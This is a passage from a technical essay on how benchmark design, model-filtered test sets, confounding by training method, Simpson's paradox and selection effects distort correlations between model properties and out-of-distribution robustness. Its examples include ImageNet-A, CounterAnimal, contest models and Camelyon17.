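However, resemblance in this feature space doesn't explain every increase in error. Stylized images look unlike any of the corruptions, yet the error of the network trained on them rose by 3.4 points. Mintun and colleagues suggest that training on stylized images mostly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in ImageNet-C̄.

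Even the new ranking depends on which corruptions are in the set. If two of the ten were removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard augmentation. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on some corruption types and holding back dissimilar ones for the final test. They also saw promise in broad augmentation methods, which produce many kinds of change. Adding dissimilar augmentations did little harm as long as a similar one was present, so a broad method has a better chance of covering an unanticipated corruption.

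ImageNet-C̄ may itself favour some methods, since Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions to differ from those in ImageNet-C but did not require them to differ from every augmentation. In Gavrikov and Keuper's pool, the best model on ImageNet-C̄ was trained with PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures. It scores 59.51%, about 8 points more than the best model trained without PixMix, but ranks fifth on ImageNet-C, with 52.99%. PixMix may make models broadly robust, or its pictures may resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C̄. Measuring the distance between the pictures and the corruptions would help distinguish these explanations.

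### Test images filtered with a particular model

ImageNet-A excludes a photograph if either of two ResNet-50s classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.

The standard ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and Keuper's pool scores 0.03% on ImageNet-A, or about two of the 7,500 images. A separately trained ResNet-50, with an attack budget of zero, scores 1.85%, or about 139 images. On ImageNet, their scores differ by only 0.34 percentage points. The gap on ImageNet-A almost certainly arises because the standard network has the same, or nearly the same, weights as a network used to filter the benchmark's images.

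Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for their own tests, and it scored 2.17%. AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, scored 1.77%. So whether ResNet-50 ranks above or below AlexNet on this benchmark depends on which trained copy researchers test.

Nevertheless, most of the difficulty remains for networks that were not used in the filtering. DenseNet-121 scored 2.16% and VGG-19 scored 2.11%, although their architectures differ from the filter's. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that these networks share weaknesses, and their results support that. The results do not show that the benchmark ranks models fairly, because a model can also score higher by making different mistakes from the filter's.

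This might help modern recipes in particular. All ten recipe-trained networks in the pool score between 6.35% and 16.73%, higher than any of the other 38 models. Mixup and CutMix, which blend training images and are common in such recipes, raised the score of Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 2.17% to 6.6% and 7.3% respectively. These methods may make networks better at difficult photographs in general, or they may move a network's errors away from those of a ResNet-50 with standard training. Filtering the original photographs again with a recipe-trained network would help distinguish these explanations.

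Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, did this kind of experiment with text. They used 18 pretrained language models in turn as the filter for four existing test sets. In each round, they fitted simple classifiers to the filter model's representations of the training examples and removed the test examples that most of these classifiers got right. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

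Stronger filters left harder examples. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filter also affected the ranking. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter shared its pretrained base, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the tested version separately from the filter, so new training runs don't remove the bias if the models start from the same pretrained weights.

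Noise explains part of the instability. MNLI has three possible answers, and strong filtering left scores at about 35–45%, so close to chance and to each other that a few examples can reorder the models. On two sets of common-sense questions, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise alone would not explain why models did so consistently badly on sets filtered with their own base model. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so rankings depended partly on disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which might reduce the bias against any one of them but would not fix the disputed labels.

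### Benchmarks for models trained on web data

CLIP and similar models train on huge collections of captioned images from the web, which include blurry photographs, compression artifacts and drawings. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) argues that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer OOD for these models. A high score may show only that a model saw the same kinds of corruption in training.

Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions for the LAION-C benchmark that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They compared the distorted images with LAION, a web-scale training set, using the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Across 58 models, accuracy varied much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C,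 where scores had leveled off.

They also trained a large vision transformer on the six distortions, which raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. They did this to show that the test is solvable, and they ask others not to train on it. However, they chose distortions that had proved difficult in early tests and set the strongest level so that either people or a particular vision transformer would perform at chance. This is a mild form of using a model to select a test, much less direct than removing every image the model gets right.

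*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used models to select individual items. It asks models that handle images and text whether a given object is in a picture. CLIP and BLIP-2 first scored how well each object's name matched the image. The hard subset contains the cases that both flagged as OOD, and most of the ten models tested were 20 to 30% less accurate on it than on the ID items. GPT-4o's accuracy also dropped by 26%, so the difficulty isn't limited to the two models used for filtering. But the ID items exclude everything that was flagged, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be against a random sample. A model built on CLIP's image network may also be at a disadvantage, for the reason Phang and colleagues found.

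Some benchmarks are designed to test one family of models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, built to expose weaknesses of CLIP models that ImageNet had not revealed. CLIP models did much worse with uncommon surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals, not to the background. If so, a model could improve on this benchmark without relying less on backgrounds.

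### How the mix of benchmarks changes the ranking

Averaging over many benchmarks dilutes the effect of any one match between a benchmark and a training method, but the result still depends on which benchmarks are included. The table illustrates this with four models from Gavrikov and Keuper's pool. It shows each model's average rank among the four across all the benchmarks, so lower is better.

| Training | ImageNet-A, -C and -C̄ | ImageNet-R, Sketch and Stylized | PGD | All seven |
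|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 1.33 | 3.00 | 3 | 2.29 |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 2.57 |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 1 | 3.00 |
| PyTorch's newer recipe | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2 | 2.14 |

PixMix, for example, ranks second on ImageNet-A and first on both sets of corruptions, so its average rank is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33. Each of the four models comes first in one column. The recipe-trained model leads overall by one place on one benchmark, and without PGD it ties with PixMix at 2.17.

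The ranking also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Weighting the three groups of benchmarks equally, rather than the individual benchmarks, moves the adversarially trained model from last place to third and the stylized model to last. Comparing average accuracy instead of ranks puts the stylized model first with 39.6%, ahead of the recipe-trained model with 37.8%, because its 91% on Stylized ImageNet raises its average. Ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so the recipe-trained model gains as much from beating the stylized model by 0.07 points on ImageNet-R as the stylized model gains from winning by 47 points on Stylized ImageNet.

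### When a matching benchmark is the right one

One could reasonably reply that the method that performs best on the shift that matters is simply better. Someone who needs a camera system to work with noisy images has no reason to object if the training images were noisy too. Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench on this principle. Each of its leaderboards for attacks specifies which changes an attacker may make, and the models on it were trained against the same kind of attack. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark for testing defenses against attacks other than those used in training.

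This reply holds when people know in advance what shift they will face, the benchmark represents that shift well, and nobody used one of the competing models to choose the test images. For images with the kinds of noise in ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian's gains are useful even if they arise because the augmentation resembles the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains on artificial corruptions will carry over to real ones that look similar. This might explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether such gains carry over, but they didn't test the idea on real-world images.

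The reply is much weaker when a benchmark represents shifts that nobody can specify. A buyer who expects unknown corruptions should put more weight on Patch Gaussian's 1.1-point gain on ImageNet-C̄ than on its 8.8-point gain on ImageNet-C. The reply also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether shape bias causes generalization. A network trained on stylized images would probably do well on Stylized ImageNet even if shape bias had no effect on any other test.

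## When the training method drives both the property and the robustness

Training on stylized images raises both a network's shape bias and its score on Stylized ImageNet. The training method is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes the two correlate across models even if neither affects the other. Confounding can also arise on benchmarks that resemble no model's training data, because a training method changes many properties of a network at once.

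### An exact definition

Let X be the model property, Y the model's robustness (its accuracy on OOD or attacked images) and M its training method. Write Yₓ for the robustness a model would have if someone set its property to x. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, use the standard condition for an effect to be free of confounding, given a set of other variables S:

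$$Y_x \perp X \mid S$$

In words, among models with the same S, the robustness a model would have at any given level of the property is unrelated to the level it actually has. A mixed pool violates this if adversarially trained networks would resist attacks better than standard ones even with the same shape bias. "Setting" shape bias is an idealization because researchers can change it only by changing the training, and two ways of reaching the same shape bias may produce networks with different robustness.

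Controlling for a variable associated with both the cause and the outcome can create bias, so statisticians' old definition of a confounder as any such variable is too loose. Suppose that augmentation affects only a network's shape bias, that the number of passes through the data affects only its robustness, and that both increase training compute. Compute is then associated with both shape bias and robustness. But among networks trained with the same compute, those with heavier augmentation must have made fewer passes, so shape bias and robustness will correlate negatively although neither affects the other.

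VanderWeele and Shpitser therefore propose a stricter definition, in which a confounder is a variable, fixed before the supposed cause, that belongs to some minimal set sufficient to remove the confounding. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be sufficient. Training cost doesn't meet this definition in the example, because there was no confounding until someone controlled for training cost.

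### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Several diagrams can fit the same correlation between the property and robustness, and the answers to the three questions about a correlation depend on which diagram is right.

| Diagram | Does the property predict robustness across the pool? | Among models trained the same way? | Would changing the property change robustness? |
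|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: method → property and method → robustness | Yes | No | No |
| Mediation: method → property → robustness | Yes | Yes, if the property still varies | Yes |
| Effect modification: the property's effect on robustness depends on the method | Depends on the mix of methods | Yes, but differently for each method | Depends on the method |

When the training method affects both the property and robustness, the right way to study the property's effect is to condition on the method, which means comparing models only with others trained the same way. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives the general rule that the variable to condition on must not be an effect of the supposed cause, and must block every path between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause. One such path runs from the property back to the method and on to robustness, and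 conditioning on the method blocks it.

In the mediation diagram, the method affects the outcome through the property, so the pooled correlation reflects a real effect of the property. Conditioning on the method doesn't bias the estimate of that effect, but it may leave too little variation in the property to measure it well. Suppose that raising the property by 0.1 adds 2 points of accuracy, and that two methods differ by 0.5 in the property while models within a method differ by about 0.01. The methods will then differ by 10 points and models within a method by about 0.2, which measurement noise can easily hide. If the property hardly varies within methods, a weak within-method correlation is therefore poor evidence that the property has no effect.

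Conditioning can also remove part or all of the effect of interest. Someone deciding whether to switch to adversarial training wants to know its total effect, including any part that works through shape bias. Comparing only models with equal shape bias would remove that part, and comparing models only within each method would remove the whole effect.

Effect modification means that the size or direction of an effect depends on another variable. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* explains that a common cause that directly affects the outcome can be both a confounder and an effect modifier, so the training method can be both. Among the 48 ResNet-50s, low-frequency bias correlated negatively with ImageNet-C accuracy in the adversarially trained group and positively in the augmentation group, which is consistent with effect modification. An average over such groups describes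 neither, so it is better to report each separately.

A within-group correlation can still be confounded if the groups are too broad. The 15 adversarially trained ResNet-50s are in one group but were trained with different attack budgets, and the budget affects both their shape bias and their PGD accuracy. Finer groups would remove this problem, but models that share every training choice differ only by random seed, so there may be almost no variation to study.

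### Splitting the covariance

The law of total covariance shows how much of a pooled relationship comes from differences between training methods:

$$\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(X,Y \mid M)] + \text{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid M], \mathbb{E}[Y \mid M])$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance among models that share a method, and the second is the covariance of the method averages. If methods that produce a high average value of the property also produce high average robustness, the second term is positive, regardless of how the property and robustness are related within each method.

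Six invented models illustrate this.

| Training | Property | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.2 | 30% |
| Standard | 0.3 | 28% |
| Standard | 0.4 | 26% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 66% |
| Adversarial | 0.6 | 64% |
| Adversarial | 0.7 | 62% |

Within each group, robustness always falls as the property rises, so the rank correlation is −1, and the covariance is −0.13. The group averages for the property and robustness are (0.3, 28) and (0.6, 64), and their covariance is +2.70. The pooled covariance is the sum of these two covariances, +2.57. It is positive only because the 36-point gap in robustness between the two methods outweighs the negative trend within each group.

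Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give the same split for correlations:

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \rho_{\text{between}}\sqrt{I_X I_Y} + \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-I_X)(1-I_Y)}$$

Here I is the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups. If that share is one half for both variables, the pooled correlation is the average of the between-group and within-group correlations. If it is close to 1 for both, the within-group correlation has little effect on the pooled one. In the example, 77% of the variance in the property and 99% of the variance in robustness lie between groups. The formula holds for Pearson's coefficient if the covariances are the same in every group, and approximately for Spearman's.

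### Splitting the pairs

Kendall's coefficient splits even more simply, because every pair of models either shares a training method or does not. If P is the total number of pairs, P_W the number within groups and P_B the number between groups, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{P_W}{P}\,\tau_W + \frac{P_B}{P}\,\tau_B$$

where each τ on the right is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs of that kind. The six models make 15 pairs. The six within-group pairs are all discordant and the nine between-group pairs are all concordant, so τ = (9 − 6)/15 = +0.2.

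The within-group part is an established statistic. Taylor (1987), in *Kendall's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients in the Presence of a Blocking Variable*, discusses adding up Kendall's coefficients from separate groups, and weighting each by its number of pairs gives exactly this part. Newson (2006), in *On the central role of Somers' D*, also compared only within groups to adjust for confounders in data on 4,848 children. When he compared only children from similar backgrounds, the association between their mothers' use of paracetamol in pregnancy and a blood marker of allergy fell from 0.053 to 0.042 but stayed positive, as often happens with adjustment.

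In the six-model example, all three coefficients combine a within-group value of −1 with a between-group value of +1, but they weight the two differently.

| Coefficient | Weight within groups | Weight between groups | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.04 | 0.87 | +0.83 |
| Spearman | 0.23 | 0.77 | +0.54 |
| Kendall | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Pearson's coefficient gives the most weight to the gap between methods because it uses the size of the gap, while Kendall's τ only counts pairs. But pair counts depend on how many models of each kind a researcher includes. If each group had 30 models instead of three, in the same pattern, there would be 870 within-group pairs and 900 between-group pairs, and τ would drop from 0.2 to about 0.02.

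In real pools with many small groups, most pairs compare models trained by different methods. In Gavrikov and Keuper's pool, only 234 of the 1,128 possible pairs fall within one of the seven training categories, and the other 79% compare models from different categories.

### Simpson's paradox

The six models are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the pooled data reverses within every group. Edward Simpson discussed it in 1951, decades after other statisticians had described similar effects. Pearl distinguishes the reversal, which is ordinary arithmetic, from the paradox, which is the feeling that it can't be right. He argues that people feel this because they interpret the associations as causal effects. No drug can harm both men and women yet help the population, unless taking it changes the proportion of men and women.

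The same principle applies to training. If raising the property lowered robustness under both standard and adversarial training, raising it in all six models without changing their training methods would lower their average robustness. The pooled correlation is positive only because the adversarially trained models have more of the property.

However, the within-group trend is sometimes the wrong one. Pearl shows that the same data can support opposite conclusions under different causal diagrams. If the groups are men and women, the separate results give the treatment's effect. But if the groups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the treatment works partly by changing blood pressure, the combined result gives its effect.

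The six models could be reread in the same way. Suppose the "property" column recorded a randomly chosen augmentation strength, and the two groups were networks with low and high shape bias after training. Splitting the models by shape bias would then remove from the comparison one way that augmentation helps, so the pooled trend would be the one to trust. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone. They have to know how the models were made or run an experiment.

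### A reversal among 150 contest models

A real example comes from a 2020 contest in which entrants proposed measures, computed from a trained neural network, to predict how well it would generalize to new data. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney analyzed 150 of the contest's image classifiers, 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each group of models had a fixed depth (number of layers), and the models within it differed mainly in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

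Martin and Mahoney compared two kinds of measure, both calculated from the network's weights without any data. For each layer they took the weight matrix **W** and found the eigenvalues λ of **W**ᵀ**W**, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. A scale metric measures how large the eigenvalues are. Theirs, LogSpectralNorm, averages the logarithm of the largest one over all L layers:

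$$\text{LogSpectralNorm} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log_{10} \lambda_l^{\max}$$

A shape metric measures how the eigenvalues are distributed. In well-trained networks the number of eigenvalues of a given size tends to fall off as a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α). A small α means a heavy tail, with relatively many large eigenvalues. The metric Alpha is the average of α over the layers.

Theory suggests that lower values are better for both metrics. Classical generalization bounds favor small norms, and Martin and Mahoney's earlier theory favors heavy tails. The table shows Kendall's coefficient between each metric and test accuracy in the four groups of house-number models, so a negative coefficient agrees with theory.

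| Group | LogSpectralNorm | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | +0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | +0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, three batch sizes | +0.60 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | +0.01 | −0.74 |
| Trend over all groups pooled | Negative | Positive |

Both trends reverse when the groups are pooled. Someone who saw only the pooled data would conclude that small norms predict accuracy and heavy tails do not. Among models of the same depth, though, Alpha behaved as its theory predicts and LogSpectralNorm did not. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy rose with LogSpectralNorm and fell with Alpha both within the groups and overall.

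Some of these coefficients are weak evidence on their own. The group with the strongest correlation for Alpha covers only six combinations of settings, and the norm was essentially unrelated to accuracy at 13 layers. Martin and Mahoney have a stake in the result, since Alpha comes from their own theory. They suggest that a third metric, AlphaHat, succeeds because it multiplies scale by shape in each layer. The reversal on house numbers disappears with AlphaHat, but on CIFAR-10 AlphaHat was almost unrelated to accuracy in five of the six groups, and in the sixth its coefficient was +0.70, which is the wrong sign.

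Martin and Mahoney do not claim that a heavier tail causes better generalization. At least two of the three training settings (batch size, dropout and weight decay) still vary within each group, and each could affect both Alpha and accuracy. Martin and Mahoney add that the pooled and within-group associations can both be correct, depending on the question.

### A similar pattern in 200 Transformers

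Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, found a similar pattern in language models. They trained 200 Transformers to translate German into English, one for each combination of five amounts of training data, eight learning rates (how far the weights move at each update) and five depths. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations.

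Lower values of the shape metrics generally went with higher BLEU scores, as expected. But when the pool included models trained with very high learning rates (1.5 and 2.0), the overall trend was the opposite of the trends within groups, because these models translated badly and pulled the fitted line toward them. Yang and colleagues call this a potential Simpson's paradox. This case is closer to the problem with robustness studies than the contest is, because learning rate is part of the training method, while depth, which varied in the contest, is part of the architecture.

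Grouping by depth was uninformative for a different reason. BLEU scores barely changed between four and eight layers, so a rank correlation across depths mostly reflected differences too small to matter.

Both of these studies concern ordinary test performance, but the reasoning also applies to OOD generalization because the two decompositions work for any pair of numbers measured on each model, wherever the test data came from. A correlation reverses when a grouping variable shifts both numbers enough to outweigh an opposite trend within the groups. Adversarial training greatly shifts both shape bias and PGD accuracy. But the studies can't show how often reversals occur in OOD research, and most confounding probably inflates or hides a correlation without reversing it.

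### Is a confounded correlation still useful for prediction?

Someone who only wants to predict robustness can ignore this confounding as long as new models come from the same mix of training methods as the old ones. Martin and Mahoney likewise say that Simpson's paradox matters less when the goal is only to win a contest.

A confounded property can still help predict robustness, as the six models show. A straight line fitted to all of them predicts a robustness of 6.4 + 88 × property. Its root mean square error is about 10 points, compared with 18 points for always guessing the overall average of 46%. The line misranks any two models trained with the same method, but choosing the one it ranks higher loses at most 4 points of robustness. It correctly ranks any two models trained with different methods, and choosing the higher-ranked one gains at least 32 points.

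The prediction is much less useful once the mix of training methods changes. If only a tenth of the models were adversarially trained, with the same pattern inside each group, Pearson's correlation would fall from 0.83 to about 0.63. If only one in a hundred were, it would be slightly negative. For a team that uses only standard training, the line would predict 41.6% for the model with a property value of 0.4, which scores 26%, and would rank the team's three models in reverse order.

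New training methods cause a similar failure. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images is less resistant to attacks than the standard network, but a rule learned from standard and adversarially trained networks would predict that it resists them well, because its shape bias is so high. Such failures become more likely once researchers treat a property as a target, because they then invent new ways to raise it.

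Reversing the prediction doesn't fix the problem either. In the translation experiments, norm-based metrics often had the wrong sign as predictors of BLEU, but Yang and colleagues advise against flipping the sign because earlier studies had found strong correlations in the other direction.

If the training method is known, it is usually better to predict robustness from it directly. In the six-model example, predicting each model's robustness as its group's average gives a typical error of 1.6 points, compared with 10 for the pooled line. Adding the property can improve the prediction further, but only with the negative slope found within the groups.

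## What happens when only some models are studied

Grouping models by training method does not help if the pool leaves out models that would have changed the result. A study may keep only the top performers, or its pool may miss some combinations of ID and OOD accuracy that models can reach. Both produce selection effects, distortions that arise because inclusion in the sample depends on the quantities studied or on their causes.

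### Range restriction

A pool drawn from the top of a leaderboard covers only part of the range of accuracies, and this alone changes a correlation. Suppose that robustness rises with a property along a straight line, with random scatter of constant size around it. The squared correlation r² is the share of the variance in robustness that the line explains. If researchers sample a narrower range of the property, so that its standard deviation is only u times the full one, the explained variance shrinks by a factor of u² while the scatter stays the same. The correlation becomes

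$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

For r = 0.8 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.32/0.68 = 0.47. The property now explains 22% of the variance instead of 64%, although its relation to robustness hasn't changed.

The formula also applies when the range of models widens. If adding extreme models to a pool makes the standard deviation 2.5 times as large, a correlation of 0.47 rises to 0.8.

The formula assumes a straight line, constant scatter and selection on one variable only. Researchers who select on accuracy instead of the property can use the same formula with u calculated from accuracy, provided the relation is also straight and the scatter constant when they predict the property from accuracy. Selecting on the property doesn't change the slope, so a study can still estimate how many points of accuracy go with a given change in the property, but selecting on accuracy also flattens the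 slope.

The lower correlation is the right one for someone choosing among the top models on a leaderboard, who needs to know how well the property predicts accuracy among those models. It is misleading only when taken as evidence that the property matters little in general.

### Collider bias

Selecting models by accuracy can also create a correlation between two causes of accuracy. If the property and the training method both affect accuracy, then accuracy is a collider, which is a variable that two others affect. In an invented pool of models, a high value of the property adds 10 points of accuracy and a better training method adds 30. The pool has equally many models with each combination of the two, so the property and the method are unrelated.

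| Property | Training method | Accuracy | In a study of models at 60% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary | 50% | No |
| High | Ordinary | 60% | Yes |
| Low | Better | 80% | Yes |
| High | Better | 90% | Yes |

Among the remaining models, all those with a low value of the property use the better method, compared with half of those with a high value. The correlation between property and method is now −0.5, because a model with a low value needs the better method to reach 60%.

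This also changes the correlation between the property and accuracy, from +0.32 in the full pool to −0.19 among the high scorers. A researcher who saw only the high scorers might conclude that the property is harmful, although it adds 10 points to every model that has it. Comparing only the models trained with the better method recovers the 10 points.

The range-restriction formula can't produce a reversal like this, because it only multiplies r by a positive number. The formula doesn't apply here because the property does not rise steadily with accuracy. The property is low at 50% accuracy, high at 60%, low at 80% and high at 90%.

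### A reversal among adversarially trained models

Among the 48 ResNet-50s, the correlation between shape bias and PGD accuracy does reverse when only the top performers are studied. Gavrikov and Keuper do not report the correlation for this group, but it can be calculated from their published scores. The first row of the table covers all 15 adversarially trained models, and each later row drops the remaining model with the lowest PGD accuracy. The last row covers the 11 models with the highest PGD accuracy of all 48.

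| Adversarially trained models kept | Lowest PGD accuracy among them | Spearman correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.88% | +0.44 |
| 14 | 30.56% | +0.31 |
| 13 | 40.05% | +0.14 |
| 12 | 46.86% | −0.09 |
| 11 | 52.57% | −0.42 |

With so few models, neither the first nor the last coefficient is significant (p is about 0.10 and 0.20, respectively), so neither is enough to conclude that shape bias helps or harms robustness.

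The sign changes because PGD accuracy rises with shape bias up to 0.45 and then falls. Of the 15 models, eight have less shape bias than the one at the peak and six have more. The correlation is about +0.98 for the nine models up to and including the peak, and −0.96 for the seven from the peak onward. The cutoff removes four models at the low end, with shape biases between 0.21 and 0.24, which leaves four before the peak and six after it.

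Removing the four models changes Pearson's correlation from +0.54 to −0.37. Range restriction along a straight line would have weakened the correlation but left it positive. The standard deviation of PGD accuracy falls from 14.1 to 5.1 points, so u is about 0.37, and the formula, which applies to Pearson's correlation, predicts about +0.23.

### Other cutoffs that change the trend

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found a similar curve for a different task, OOD detection, in which a detector has to flag images that belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. They applied 21 detection methods to 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The standard network had an accuracy of 76.19%. Among models at or below that level, the Spearman correlation between ID accuracy and detection performance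 was +0.38. Among models at or above it, the correlation was −0.08, and over all models it was 0.04.

The models less accurate than the standard network were mostly adversarially trained, and detection declined among models with advanced training recipes. Selecting models within a range of accuracy therefore also affected which training methods were included. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported a positive correlation partly because many of them lacked models trained in such varied ways. The decline in detection was slight on average, but it was pronounced for the detectors SCALE and ReAct and absent for KLM.

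A sample of models can be selective even without a cutoff on performance. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied language models on a public leaderboard that includes MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the two tests correlated at about +0.5. Among the 188 models with public scores for each subtask, a group that over-represents well-known models, the correlation was −0.64.

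Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. But when they controlled for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the smaller group, so size explains little of the gap. They also mention selection and training style as possible causes of the remaining negative correlation.

Studying only strong models can also inflate a correlation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) searches for the best predictor of each benchmark among the other benchmarks, and warns that some strong correlations between unrelated subjects are based on only five frontier models. The strongest of the five models overall tends to lead on both benchmarks. Chance may also contribute, because two unrelated benchmarks have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five models in the same order, and a search through many benchmarks makes such matches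 likely.

### Accuracy on the line

Selection also affects how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. The near-perfect fit on ImageNet-V2 described earlier comes from a study of more than 3,000 models, in which Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy along a nearly straight line on many other datasets too:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + b$$

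The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy to a position on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. A model's height above the line is its effective robustness, the OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts.

For models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variation on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the test set. For satellite images taken in later years, it explained 98.4%. Neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbors, fell on the same line. So did networks with different hyperparameters and networks tested after each pass through the training data.

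The line did not always fit well. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, it explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that neighboring pixels varied together in the same way. Results on the tissue slides mentioned earlier, from the Camelyon17 dataset, did not form a precise line.

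Miller and colleagues also proved that a linear relation arises in a simplified setting with two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centers by α and the clouds' spread by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. For any linear classifier, the probit-transformed accuracies before and after the shift then lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the models picks the direction, the relation can be far from linear.

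Miller and colleagues noted that the line could let developers focus on a single metric. In *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found a clear line only on some datasets, but never found a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. They advised practitioners who want OOD robustness to concentrate on reducing ID error.

### Inverse trends on tissue slides

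Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies found no trade-off because of the models they included. Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, where a classifier has to recognize tumor tissue in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

They started from ten networks with the same architecture, which the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds. They kept each network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer, with ten more seeds and for one to ten epochs. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 standard classifiers.

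They then repeated the retraining with a method that makes classifiers differ from one another. It trains 24 last layers together and adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

h denotes the network's features for image x, and the gradient of classifier gᵢ shows which features its output is most sensitive to. The penalty is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so training pushes them to rely on different ones.

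Teney and colleagues plotted the classifiers from each of the ten original networks separately. Among standard classifiers from the same network, changing the retraining seed made little difference, but changing the number of epochs produced a trend in nearly every plot, with OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. This trend was sometimes hard to see without enlarging the plot, because the standard classifiers covered a narrow range of ID accuracy. The diverse classifiers made it obvious because they covered a much wider range. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

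To test whether the choice of models could hide the falling trends, they plotted only the standard classifiers retrained for ten epochs, which were 100 of the 1,000, and combined all ten networks in one plot. The trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band, with nearly the same ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same kind of band.

Two things had gone wrong. Fixing the number of epochs removed the main source of variation within each network. Merging the networks then added large differences in OOD accuracy between them that were unrelated to the trade-off. The second problem resembles pooling training methods, although the original networks differed only in their random seed.

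### Why the two accuracies can move in opposite directions

A trade-off arises when a model can use a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training distribution but misleads in the new one. Teney and colleagues proved for linear regression that adding such a feature lowers the ID error and, if the feature's reliability changes enough between the distributions, raises the OOD error.

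An invented example shows the size the effect could have. Suppose that cell shape gives the right diagnosis on 85% of slides in every hospital. Stain color gives the right diagnosis on 95% of slides from the training hospitals but only 40% from a new one. If a classifier goes by color on a randomly chosen share w of the slides and by shape on the rest, its accuracies in percent are

$$\text{acc}_D = 85 + 10w, \qquad \text{acc}_{D'} = 85 - 45w$$

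Raising w from 0 to 0.2 increases ID accuracy by 2 points and reduces OOD accuracy by 9. If training also makes the classifier better at recognizing cell shape, both accuracies rise at first, and OOD accuracy starts to fall only once color begins to dominate.

### Five further datasets

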